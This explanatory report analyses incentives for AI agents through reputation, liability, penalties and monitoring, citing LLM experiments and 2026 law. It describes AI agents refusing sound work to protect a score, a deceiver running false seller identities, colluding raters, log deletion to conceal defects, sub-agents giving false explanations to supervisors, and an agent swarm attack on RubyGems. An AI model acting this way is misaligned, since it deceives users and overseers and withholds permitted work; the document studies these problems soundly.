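If an agent earns a profit π on every job, the present value of its profits from future jobs is δπ/(1 − δ), where the discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of profit on the next job. The discount factor is lower for an agent that is impatient or may soon be out of business.

The test suite described earlier costs the coder 0.5 and raises soundness from 0.7 to 0.9. With a harm share of 0, a coder gains 0.2 by skipping it. A coder who always runs it earns 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.35 per change. At a discount factor of 0.95, this future income is worth 6.65. If clients had some way to detect a skipped test, a chance of just over 3% that they would notice and leave would be enough to deter the coder from skipping it.

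Clients usually see only the results. If they leave after the first defect, even a careful coder has a 0.1 chance of losing them after each change, which reduces the value of its future income to 2.29. Skipping the test suite raises the chance of a defect from 0.1 to 0.3. The added 0.2 chance of losing the client costs the coder 0.46 in expected future income, more than the 0.2 it gains by skipping the suite. Running the tests remains worthwhile for any discount factor of at least 0.80.

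A partial harm share makes this easier. If the coder bears a quarter of the users' losses, it gains only 0.1 by skipping the suite, and a discount factor of 0.67 is enough. So a platform that can't charge agents for all of the harm can still rely less on their reputation by charging them for part of it.

Reputation only works on an agent that has future profit to lose. If competition cut the coder's profit to 0.05 per change, it would skip the tests however patient it was. At a discount factor of 0.95, it has to earn at least 0.15 per change to keep running them. Klein and Leffler concluded that the price of a reliable product will generally be above the perfectly competitive price. That higher price also gives sellers a reason to invest in assets useful only to their own firm, such as brand advertising. A seller that cheats its customers loses the return on that investment, so heavy advertising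 is a sign that it will probably deliver the quality it promised.

Competition between firms run by language models can destroy this kind of profit. In one market simulated in *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), five firms sold an identical product for a year, and customers bought from the cheapest firm they saw. When each customer compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those run by GPT 5.4 went bankrupt, while none of those run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. When customers compared all five, at least 65% went bankrupt with every model, even if all the firms were told to price above cost. The simulation did not test reputation, because the product had no quality to cheat on, but a firm that expects to sell at a loss has no future profit to protect by keeping a good reputation.

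### Reputation among agents that never meet again

The coder's clients could punish it by leaving. Agents that never deal with each other twice need a different arrangement, called indirect reciprocity, in which they help those who have helped others. In Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's 1998 model, a donor can give up c to provide a recipient with a larger benefit b. Helping raises the donor's "image score" and refusing lowers it, and donors help only recipients whose scores are high enough.

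Let q be the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score. In a population of such donors, an agent that helps others pays c for each b it receives, so it earns b − c. An agent that never helps pays nothing, but it receives b only when the donor doesn't know its score, which gives it (1 − q)b on average. Helping pays better if

q > c/b.

If help costs 1 and is worth 5, donors need to know the recipient's score more than 20% of the time.

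Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested indirect reciprocity in language models with a framework called ALIGN. After each donation or refusal, the recipient posts a message about the donor that everyone can read. Agents alternate between the two roles, so a donor that gives now gives up c and can expect to receive b one round later. Zhu and colleagues proved that these messages can sustain cooperation in an endless game if the discount factor is at least c/b. Cooperation may still fail, because universal refusal is also an equilibrium. The recipient also gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth.

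If the game has a known end, self-interested agents should never give. Nobody has a reason to give during the last round, so a good reputation is worth nothing in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

In the experiment, nine copies of a model played 36 rounds with c = 1 and b = 5, and no pair met twice. Each copy was instructed to maximize its own long-term payoff. The discount factor was 0.99 except in the last column below, where it was 0.1, too low for cooperation to be worthwhile. Each figure is the average cooperation rate over five runs.

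| Model | No gossip, endless game | Gossip, endless game | Gossip, known end | Gossip, endless game, discount factor 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
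| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |

The top two models behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts for self-interested agents. GPT-4o mini nearly always cooperated once there was gossip, even when cooperating was not in its interest, so it probably wasn't calculating the value of its reputation. The prompts stated that messages were permanent and that future agents might act on them, which may have helped the other models calculate this value.

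ALIGN agents also traded in a market with six sellers and six buyers. A high-quality product cost the seller 1 to make, and a low-quality one cost nothing. Buyers could pay 3 for a customized product or 1 for a standard one, and a customized product was worth the extra money only if it was high-quality. With public reviews, sellers running on DeepSeek's reasoning mode raised their share of high-quality products from 11% to 99%, and the share of buyers choosing customized products rose from 8% to 95%. Sellers running on Kimi-K2 improved quality almost as much, from 26% to 99%, but their buyers chose customized products only 38% of the time. Those sellers' average earnings fell from 1.05 to 0.76 per round. They had good reputations but usually did not receive the higher price that Klein and Leffler's argument requires.

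### Choosing partners by reputation

Agents that can choose their partners can use reputation to avoid bad ones. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built RepuNet, a system in which language-model agents form opinions of one another, pass on gossip, and decide whom to deal with again. Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and invested money with partners who could break their agreements. The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table gives cooperation rates in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

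| Version of the system | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added only two to four percentage points once agents kept their own opinions of each other. This doesn't contradict the ALIGN results, because ALIGN's agents never met the same partner twice in the donation game and could judge partners only by gossip. Results were similar in the prisoner's dilemma with two other models, where cooperation rose from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

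Half of the agents in RepuNet were instructed to be altruistic and half to be self-interested, so reputation could increase cooperation partly by letting the altruists find each other and drop everyone else. The networks did develop this way, with cooperative agents in dense clusters and exploitative ones on the outside. Reputation could have a smaller effect in a population with no altruists to start the clusters.

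### The price of a good name and the cost of a new one

For people, the best-known measurement of a reputation's value comes from an eBay field experiment. Paul Resnick, Richard Zeckhauser and colleagues published it in 2006. An established dealer in vintage postcards sold matched lots under his usual name and under new names with little history. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when he used his usual name. A smaller experiment compared new names with and without one or two negative ratings, and found no effect on what buyers would pay.

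An 8% price premium for an established reputation can deter a good deal of fraud. Suppose a dealer takes $100 for postcards that cost him $60 and never sends them, which gains him $60 over an honest sale. If he then has to sell at a newcomer's prices, he loses about $8 on each later sale of that size, so the fraud doesn't pay if he expected to make at least eight more sales. A dealer who planned to retire after five more sales would still profit from the fraud.

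The premium is also roughly what a dealer loses by abandoning a damaged name and opening a new account. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed communities where new names are free. If such a community fully trusts newcomers, members can cheat and start again under a new name. It therefore has to treat newcomers worse than established members, which also hurts honest newcomers. As alternatives, they considered entry fees and anonymous identifiers that each person can obtain only once.

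A coder that loses its clients after a defect could rejoin under a new name. At a discount factor of 0.95, the platform would have to charge a rejoining fee of about 1.05, three times the coder's profit per change, to make it run the tests. A careful coder would sometimes pay the fee too, because one in ten of its changes is still defective. This would reduce its profit of 0.35 per change by about 0.10 on average.

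Karten and colleagues tested easily replaced identities in another *Agent Bazaar* market, where 12 sellers offered used cars to 12 buyers over 50 rounds. A single deceiver ran up to nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones, varying the writing style so that the listings did not look alike. Buyers saw five listings at a time with the sellers' reputations, and rated the seller after each purchase. A seller's reputation was the share of positive votes among its last ten. New sellers started at 0.8, and the deceiver replaced any identity that fell below 0.3.

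The deceiver took less than 5% of the market's revenue with three false identities. With nine, it took 10% to 17%, depending on whether the buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4. That is a small share for someone who controls three quarters of the sellers. But buyers became more reluctant to buy anything, and bids fell from about ten per round to six. Honest sellers and buyers therefore lost trades even when nobody was deceived.

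Honest sellers' reputations stayed close to perfect while those of the false identities fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but buyers did not use this difference consistently. When Karten and colleagues told Gemini buyers to check each price and reputation against the description, the deceiver's share of revenue fell by about 30% in the market with six false identities, and the buyers' average result improved from a large loss to nearly breaking even. Each setting had only three runs. The published results are for markets with visible reputations, so they can't show how badly buyers would have done without them. New identities always started with a reputation of 0.8. Friedman and Resnick's argument suggests a lower starting score, which would have made replacing a false identity less attractive but also made it harder for an honest newcomer to sell its first car.

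### Ratings from the wrong people

In all of these games and markets, the agent harmed by bad behaviour could report it. An agent that was refused a donation could post a complaint, and the buyer of a bad car could vote against the seller. The users of a defective program cannot do the same if the only ratings are those the coder and the reviewer give each other.

The reviewer will still notice some of the harm, because the agents also have to repair defects. Marking the coder down for these repairs indirectly protects the users. But a change that leaks users' data and never needs repair would not lower the coder's score.

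Partners may even reward each other for shipping bad work. Suppose coders rate reviewers, and each approval adds 0.1 to the reviewer's score. A reviewer with a harm share of 0.3 and half of the surplus approves changes with a soundness of at least 0.52 if it doesn't care about its score. This threshold falls to 0.48 with a reputation weight of 1, and to 0.29 with a weight of 5. A larger weight makes the problem worse here because the score measures how agreeable the reviewer is.

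An agent can also give a good rating in return for a favor, at no loss to itself. Zhu and colleagues tested a similar kind of collusion by adding two agents that never donated, praised each other and accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two colluders, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and stopped helping agents who had refused them. Clients who never see the users' losses have no such experience to check the ratings against.

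Ratings can be too generous without any collusion. In RepuNet's energy-saving game, about 90% of gossip was positive, but much of the praise may have been deserved, since 85% of agents were taking part by the end. In one ALIGN experiment, a recipient running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made a clearer error, publicly thanking a donor for cooperating when the donor had just refused. Reasoning models in the ALIGN experiments usually criticized refusals, but chat models mostly responded with neutral comments.

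Inflated ratings matter less when the agent is patient. At a discount factor of 0.95, the coder runs its tests even if clients hear about only a little over a fifth of its defects. At 0.85, clients have to hear about 71% of them. But no amount of patience helps if ratings leave out harm to users altogether.

### Refusing useful work to protect a score

A strong concern for reputation can make an agent refuse work that it should accept. The coder whose clients leave after the first defect has a future worth 2.29 to lose. If it is offered a finished change with a soundness of 0.65, shipping it would raise total welfare by 0.25 and bring the coder 0.475 from the surplus. But the coder refuses, because a 35% risk of losing its clients is an expected loss of 0.80. It turns down every finished change with a soundness below about 0.74, even though its incentive for care is still too weak, at 3.79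 per unit of soundness instead of 5.

Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki described a more extreme case in *Bad Reputation* (2003). A car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. Honest mechanics want to do the right repair, while bad ones always replace the engine. Customers see only which repairs a mechanic has done in the past, so an honest mechanic who replaces an engine looks more like a bad one. To protect their reputation, honest mechanics may do a tune-up on a car that needs a new engine. Customers who foresee this have no reason to hire them, and the market can collapse. Greater patience makes the problem worse, because patient mechanics care more about how they look to future customers.

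This result holds only if customers can't check afterwards whether the repair was necessary and can stay away altogether. Reviewers could face a similar problem if bad reviewers approved everything. An honest reviewer might then reject some good changes to look strict, and coders would stop sending it work.

A platform that adds points directly to agents' payoffs can also set their weight too high. With no harm share, the right values for the points were +1 for a good change and −2.5 for a defect. If the platform doubles them, a unit of soundness is worth 8.5 to the coder instead of 5, and the coder ships finished work only if its soundness is at least 0.65. The coder also tests too much. Given a change with soundness 0.7 and the smooth testing costs used earlier, it tests until the change is certain to be good. This takes time worth 1.125 and yields an improvement worth 1.5, for a net gain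 of 0.375. Less testing would have achieved a net gain of 0.5. As the weight grows further, the threshold for shipping finished work approaches 0.71, the soundness at which the coder expects its score to stay the same.

Scores that account for difficulty would reduce the temptation to pick easy work. A platform could compare a coder's defects with those of other coders on similar changes, so that a coder who did a risky change well would gain from it. The platform would have to judge how risky each change was before anyone worked on it, and a coder who can make ordinary work look difficult will earn a better score than it deserves.

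## What if the harm is hidden, late or more than the agent can pay?

The harm share that an agent acts on is the share it expects to pay, which can be far below the share that a rule assigns to it. Suppose a platform charges the coder for the users' whole loss of 2 whenever someone traces a defect to it, but that happens with only a quarter of defects. The coder then expects to pay 0.5 per defect, so its effective harm share is 0.25 instead of 1. In general,

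effective harm share = chance of having to pay × present value of the payment ÷ harm.

| What follows a defect that costs users 2 | Expected payment | Effective harm share |
|---|---|---|
| The coder always pays 2 | 2.00 | 1 |
| The coder pays 2, a quarter of the time | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The coder pays 8, a quarter of the time | 2.00 | 1 |
| The coder owes 8, a quarter of the time, but has only a deposit of 3 to lose | 0.75 | 0.375 |
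| The same, but the bill arrives two years later | 0.48 | 0.24 |

In the last row, the coder gives a payment due next year 0.8 times the weight of one due today, partly because the coder may be out of business by then.

A small change in the deposit or the tracing rate can decide whether the coder runs the test suite from the earlier example. It runs the tests only if its harm share is at least 0.5. If the platform traces a quarter of defects, the coder skips the tests with a deposit of 3 and runs them with a deposit of 4. The platform could also keep the deposit at 3 and get the coder to run the tests by tracing a third of defects.

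### Larger penalties for harm that rarely comes to light

Gary Becker set out the standard remedy for hidden harm in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). If a platform detects only a quarter of defects, a penalty of 8, four times the harm, gives the coder the same incentive as a certain charge of 2. A designer may prefer to detect less and punish more, because investigations take people's time while a fine only transfers money. Suppose it costs 0.4 to investigate whether a change has harmed anyone. A platform that investigates every change and charges 2 for a defect spends 0.4 per change. If it investigates one change in twenty and charges 40, it spends an average of 0.02 per change, and the coder's expected payment is the same.

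Multiplied penalties make careful agents' earnings depend on luck. With a penalty of 8, a coder whose changes have soundness 0.8 earns 0.30 per change on average, but incurs the penalty on one change in twenty. A risk-averse coder may therefore refuse good work. Larger penalties also make concealment more valuable. If deleting logs halves the chance of discovery, a coder that knows it has shipped a defect gains 0.25 by deleting them when the penalty is 2, and 1.0 when the penalty is 8.

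*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyses a way round both problems. The platform charges 8 to coders it catches and slightly less than 2 to coders who report their own defects. A coder that discovers a defect then does better to report it, and the users find out sooner. But if the coder has only 3 to lose, it loses just 0.75 on average by staying silent, so it will report only if the charge for reporting is below 0.75.

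Taking everything an agent has for any offence also leaves it no financial reason to prefer a minor offence to a serious one, as George Stigler pointed out in 1970. The coder would lose its whole deposit for a brief outage, just as it would for a leak of private data. People may not treat a rare large penalty like a frequent small one, either. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of research on crime concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

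### Agents with too little to lose

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay what a court orders. Steven Shavell analysed the effect on incentives in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a precaution costs the coder 0.5 and cuts the chance of a loss of 20 from 10% to 5%. This lowers the total expected loss by 1, which is more than the precaution costs. But a coder with assets of 3 can lose no more than 3, so the precaution saves it only 0.15 and it doesn't take it. The coder would need assets of at least 10 for the precaution to be worthwhile.

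The coder's loss also stops growing once the damage exceeds its assets. A coder with 3 loses 3 whether the damage is 20 or 2,000, so it gains nothing from steps that only make an accident less harmful, such as backing up users' data. It will also accept jobs it should refuse. If a job pays 1 and the coder takes no precautions, the users expect to lose 2 while the coder expects to gain 0.7.

A negligence rule can motivate care in coders with fewer assets than strict liability requires. If courts charge only coders who skipped the precaution, a careful coder pays only the 0.5 for the precaution, while a careless one has a 10% chance of losing its assets. Assets of 5 are then enough to motivate care, because the expected loss from skipping the precaution is also 0.5. Strict liability requires assets of 10, because a careful coder still pays for the accidents that the precaution fails to prevent.

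A deposit, or a minimum level of assets, ensures that the money exists. A deposit also deals with late harm if the platform keeps it until claims are likely to have come in. But the coder can't use the money in the meantime. If it could have earned an extra 8% a year by investing a deposit of 10 in its own business, the deposit costs it 0.8 a year, which is more than the precaution costs. The expense makes sense only if one deposit covers many jobs. Requiring a deposit also shuts out coders who are careful but poor.

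Insurance spreads the cost, but a coder with assets of 3 has little reason to buy it. Even a careful coder would pay at least 1 for full cover, to avoid an expected loss of only 0.15 from its own assets. The law therefore has to make insurance compulsory. If the insurer can check whether the coder takes the precaution, it can charge a careful coder 1 instead of 2, and the coder then spends 0.5 on the precaution to save 1 on the premium. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, and the coder has even less reason to take care than it had without insurance.

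*AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (Keith, 2026) reports that a congressional panel discussed compulsory insurance for AI in October 2026. One model discussed was the Price-Anderson Act, which requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance and contribute to a common pool after a serious accident, but also limits their liability. The experts thought AI would be hard to insure because it is changing quickly and different companies' systems may have the same weaknesses. Shared weaknesses can lead to many claims at once. For example, an insurer covering 1,000 unrelated coders, each with a 5% chance of causing a loss of 20, can expect claims of about 1,000. If all of them use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the claims come to 20,000.

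The law can also hold someone richer liable, usually the coder's employer. An employer that can pay the full 20 gains 1 from a precaution that costs 0.5, and it can see more easily than a court whether the coder takes it. But supervision costs money, and companies can hand dangerous work to small contractors with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. They inferred this by comparing more and less hazardous industries, so other differences between those industries could account for some of the increase.

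### Strong pay for the wrong part of the job

Even an agent with plenty of money may neglect harm that nobody can measure. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied agents who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Paying more for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others.

Suppose the platform can count the support tickets that a coder closes but can't measure soundness. Each extra ticket is worth 1 to the platform, but it takes time from testing and lowers the soundness of the coder's current change by 0.2. The combined loss to everyone is 0.2 × 5 = 1. With an even split of the surplus and a harm share of 0, the coder bears 0.3 of this loss and already takes it into account. The other 0.7 falls on others, so the best bonus is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 per ticket. A bonus of 1, the ticket's full value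 to the platform, would lead the coder to close too many tickets and test too little.

| Effective harm share | Loss to others from an extra ticket | Best bonus per ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A platform that can't make the coder pay for defects should also pay it less for speed. In Holmström and Milgrom's most extreme case, the best bonus is zero. If an employee on a fixed salary is willing to do a reasonable amount of work and divide it sensibly, any bonus for the measured part could make them abandon the rest. They used this to explain why it might be better to pay teachers a fixed wage than to reward them for pupils' test scores. They also suggest separating the jobs, so that one agent closes tickets for a bonus and another tests the code for a fixed salary.

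The same reasoning applies to penalties. Users notice a crash immediately but may never learn about a data leak. A large penalty for every defect traced to the coder would lead it to spend its testing time on crashes, and leaks might become more common.

### Who has a reason to check?

All of these remedies need someone to notice careless work and report it, which takes time and may cause resentment. Dutta, Levine and Modica (2021), in *The whip and the Bible*, model a group with two types of member. "Acolytes" have internalised the group's norms and feel guilty if they break them, while "opportunists" feel no guilt. After one member has worked, another sees a signal of whether the work met the norm and decides whether to report a bad signal. A report penalises the worker but also hurts the monitor in proportion to the penalty, so opportunists never report anyone.

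Suppose the penalty for skipping tests is P, a reviewer loses 0.2P by reporting, and an acolyte who stays silent suffers guilt worth 0.5. Acolytes then report only if P is at most 2.5. Suppose also that half of the reviewers are acolytes, that a coder who skips the tests always looks careless, and that one who runs them looks careless one time in ten. A coder who skips the tests is then penalized half of the time, compared with 5% of the time for one who runs them. With P at its maximum of 2.5, skipping the tests raises the expected penalty by 0.45 × 2.5 = 1.125, so the group can enforce tests that cost the coder up to 1.125. If only a fifth of reviewers were acolytes, the limit would be 0.45, too low for a test suite that costs 0.5.

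Becker's remedy can fail in such a group. With a penalty of 8, the reviewer would lose 1.6 by making a report, which outweighs the guilt of staying silent, so nobody would report and the chance of detection would fall to zero. Dutta and colleagues assume that the reviewer's loss from reporting is proportional to the penalty. This is plausible if the reviewer has to work with the coder afterwards, but less so if reports are anonymous and someone else deals with the consequences.

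The evidence comes mainly from a public-goods experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000), in which each member of a group of four could contribute up to 20 tokens. In the last of ten rounds with changing partners, people contributed an average of 1.9 tokens if they couldn't punish one another and 12.3 if they could. Punishing cost money, and roughly half the participants were willing to pay. Dutta and colleagues show that their model fits these results if about half of them are acolytes. The model's fit to bargaining experiments is mixed and depends on why people value fairness.

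In the model, the number of penalties is also a poor measure of how well a group works. When a setting is too minor to affect how many acolytes the group has, penalties can be rare either because almost nobody will report or because so many members work carefully that the group doesn't need penalties.

A platform can also give self-interested reviewers a reason to check. David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) proposes that an employer occasionally and secretly ask a worker to do something wrong, then reward the monitor for reporting it. A platform could plant a known defect in one change out of twenty. If a thorough review costs the reviewer 0.25 and always finds the planted defect, a reward of more than 5 per planted defect found makes the review worthwhile. The platform would also have to charge reviewers for false alarms, or they could earn the reward by reporting every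 change.

Supervising software agents creates similar problems on a larger scale. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee that agents often work too fast and do too much for humans to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) explains why this monitoring is difficult even within one system. A supervising agent usually receives its sub-agents' finished outputs, but not everything they read or their reasoning. If it asks a sub-agent for an explanation, the sub-agent may give one that doesn't match what it did.

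### Reports that are cheap to write and expensive to check

Many open-source projects depend on volunteers who check other people's work out of conviction. Language models have made that work much easier to produce. Someone can ask a model to find a security flaw in a program and submit the answer without reading it. The maintainers still have to find out whether the flaw exists, and the reporter does none of that checking.

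The best-known case is curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its bug bounty, which began in 2019, paid people more than $100,000 in total for reporting 87 confirmed security vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, wrote in 2025 that three or four people reviewed each report and that each might spend between half an hour and three hours on it. The share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities fell from above 15% to below 5% that year. If a report takes three hours in total to review, finding each real vulnerability takes 20 hours at 15% and 60 hours at 5%. Stenberg ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit badly researched reports, whether or not AI had written them.

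A refundable deposit could have kept the bounty for good reports. Suppose a review costs $150 and a real vulnerability is worth $1,500 to the project. A report is then worth reading if it has at least a 10% chance of being right. If the bounty is $500 and submitting is free, people can expect to gain from sending in a report with almost any chance of being right. If they lose a deposit of about $56 when the report is wrong, they can expect to gain only when that chance is above 10%. However, a deposit can't filter out people who wrongly believe what the model told them, and Stenberg thought that many reporters sincerely wanted to help. It could also discourage someone who has found a real flaw but doesn't trust the project to judge the report fairly.

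Projects have tried other remedies. Curl threatened to ban and publicly ridicule people who wasted its time, but a banned reporter can open another account. In January 2026, the drawing tool tldraw began automatically closing all code contributions from outsiders. Mitchell Hashimoto, creator of the terminal program Ghostty, released Vouch, a system that lets a project accept contributions only from people vouched for by someone it trusts. This protects maintainers' time but makes it harder for a capable newcomer to start.

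By the spring of 2026, Stenberg said that poor reports had largely stopped and that the new problem was the number of good ones, which were mostly found with the help of AI and were arriving faster than before. The improvement in quality may be due as much to better models as to the end of the bounty. The maintainers still spend time reading the reports, but the reports are now usually useful.

### Why an AI agent's bill goes to a company

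An AI agent is the extreme case of a judgment-proof defendant, since it has no assets and can't be sued. Its effective harm share is zero unless the law holds a person or company liable for what it does, as American law generally does. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm article, explains that a standard summary of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as a legal agent. Under a uniform law that nearly every state has adopted, a company can be bound by a contract its software makes, even if no employee has seen it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a wrong answer from its website chatbot, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told the congressional panel that Keith covered that lawyers would pursue the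 company rather than the model.

Those who might have to pay include the model's developer, the vendor that built it into a product, and the business that used it. Which of them pays depends on the legal theory. The main federal law against hacking generally requires intent or knowledge, so it is hard to apply to a company that didn't know its agent was breaking into someone's systems. It also gives companies a reason not to look too closely at what their agents do. Negligence law gives them less reason to look away, because a company can be liable for harm it should have foreseen and prevented.

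### Chains of agents from several firms

Deciding who pays is harder when several companies' agents work on one task. Srinivasan, in a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes a coordinating agent that splits a request among specialised agents from other companies. The coordinating agent chooses them while it works, so no person may have approved the combination, and the business that made the request may not know which agents took part. The agents often keep no record of what they passed to one another. Without that record, a victim has little chance of showing which company's agent caused the harm, and a court has no sound basis for dividing the blame.

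Even tracing harm to a single company can depend on luck. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a public library of software packages, to suspend new registrations. According to Dickinson Wright, independent researchers later connected the attack to a swarm of OpenAI's agents, partly because some packages had "oai" in their names. OpenAI said it was investigating.

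Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record of every handoff between agents and a verifiable identity that links each agent to its developer. Both would raise the chance that the responsible company has to pay. She also asks legislators to set rules for dividing the harm, such as a presumption that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible. Suppose three companies supply agents to a chain and any one of them can cause a loss of 20. If courts divide untraceable losses equally, a company that prevents such a loss saves only a third of it. If the coordinating agent's developer pays all of it, that developer has the full incentive to choose reliable partners, but the partners have no incentive to prevent losses unless the developer can recover money from them. Recovering money requires records and a contract with companies that its agent may have chosen only seconds earlier.

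### The law at the end of 2026

California's AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*), in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and present evidence that others were at fault. When several companies' systems interact, the law's wording seems to deny all of them the defence, though Srinivasan objects that it doesn't specify which company loses it. The larger problem is that each company can still blame the others, and the section has no rule for dividing responsibility if nobody can trace the harm.

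*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for EU member states to write it into national law.

Several of its rules raise the chance that someone pays. If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable, which helps if one of them can't pay. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Companies can't use a contract to limit what they owe the victim. Claims generally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

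The directive still leaves out a good deal of harm. Only natural persons can claim compensation under it, and they can claim for lost data only if they didn't use the data for professional purposes. A business that loses its customer records to a defective program therefore has no claim, though a private user who loses family photographs may have one. Free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt. A company that builds a small firm's software into its own product can also agree by contract not to recover damages from that firm. The small firm remains liable to victims, but if they sue only the other company, the small firm pays nothing.

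The United States had no federal statute on liability for AI agents when Dickinson Wright published its article in November 2026. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Companies that knowingly run an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused damage by hacking. Under the "reason to know" standard, developers would gain less from not checking whether an agent can hack. But the bill deals with hacking, so it would not help users who lose data because of an ordinary defect. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue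 AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported on 7 October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

Contracts can move the cost from the AI provider to its customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term can't bind a victim who never agreed to it, but it can determine which company finally pays. If customers understood the risk, they could demand a lower price or choose a safer provider, so the provider would still have a reason to improve its model. But a small customer may be unable to judge the risk or to pay for the harm. If it has assets of 3 and the AI causes a loss of 20, its effective harm share is at most 0.15. Unless the victim can sue the provider directly, the provider bears none of the rest, even though it may be the only company able to correct the fault.

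## What do simulations with scripted and learning agents show?

In a simulation, a researcher can raise the share of harm that agents bear and keep everything else the same, which is almost impossible with real firms. A scripted agent follows fixed rules whatever it earns, so charging it for harm reduces its income without changing its behaviour. A learning agent changes its behaviour to increase its reward, so a charge can make it more careful.

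### Seven types of scripted agent

In SWARM, a simulation by Aiersilan and Savitt, agents propose joint work to one another and accept or refuse it. Nobody can directly observe whether the work is good, so SWARM estimates its soundness from four signs: progress on the task, the amount of rework, rejections and warnings from a checker, and how engaged the partner is. Progress has a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each. The result is a score v between −1 and 1, which the program converts into a soundness of 1/(1 + e^(−2v)).

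Suppose an agent makes progress of 0.8, needs no rework, gets no rejections, and leaves its partner's engagement unchanged. Its score is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.72, so the soundness is 0.81. One round of rework would lower it to 0.71.

| Agent type | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Honest | Makes good progress and needs almost no rework |
| Opportunistic | Saves effort for quick gains and ignores harm to outsiders |
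| Deceptive | Makes no real progress but keeps its partner engaged and hides rework |
| Adversarial | Tries to cause as much harm as possible |
| Adaptive adversarial | Does the same, but behaves well for a while after a suspension |
| Cautious | Works only with agents that have a clean record; one variant copies its partner's behaviour |
| Threshold dancer | Keeps its score just good enough to avoid suspension |

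An agent can easily inflate its estimated soundness. A deceptive agent that makes no progress but avoids rework and rejections and keeps its partner fully engaged has a score of 0.6 and a soundness of 0.77, almost as high as the honest agent in the example. SWARM uses the same estimate to calculate payoffs, harm and safety, so harm that the four signs miss is missing from all of the results. The published description is also inconsistent, because the formula can't produce a soundness below 0.12 but the reported average for adversarial agents is 0.098.

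Aiersilan and Savitt ran seven scenarios with five to ten agents each. Each run had 20 rounds of 15 steps. They repeated every scenario with five random seeds, which determine the chance events in a run.

### A charge that the agents could not respond to

In one set of runs, Aiersilan and Savitt raised the harm share from 0 to 1 and recorded what they call toxicity, the average probability that accepted work is harmful. Toxicity stayed at 0.315 while measured welfare fell from 262 to −67.5. They concluded that the charge moved the cost of harm onto the agents without making them safer, and that charging agents for all of the harm made the system unsustainable.

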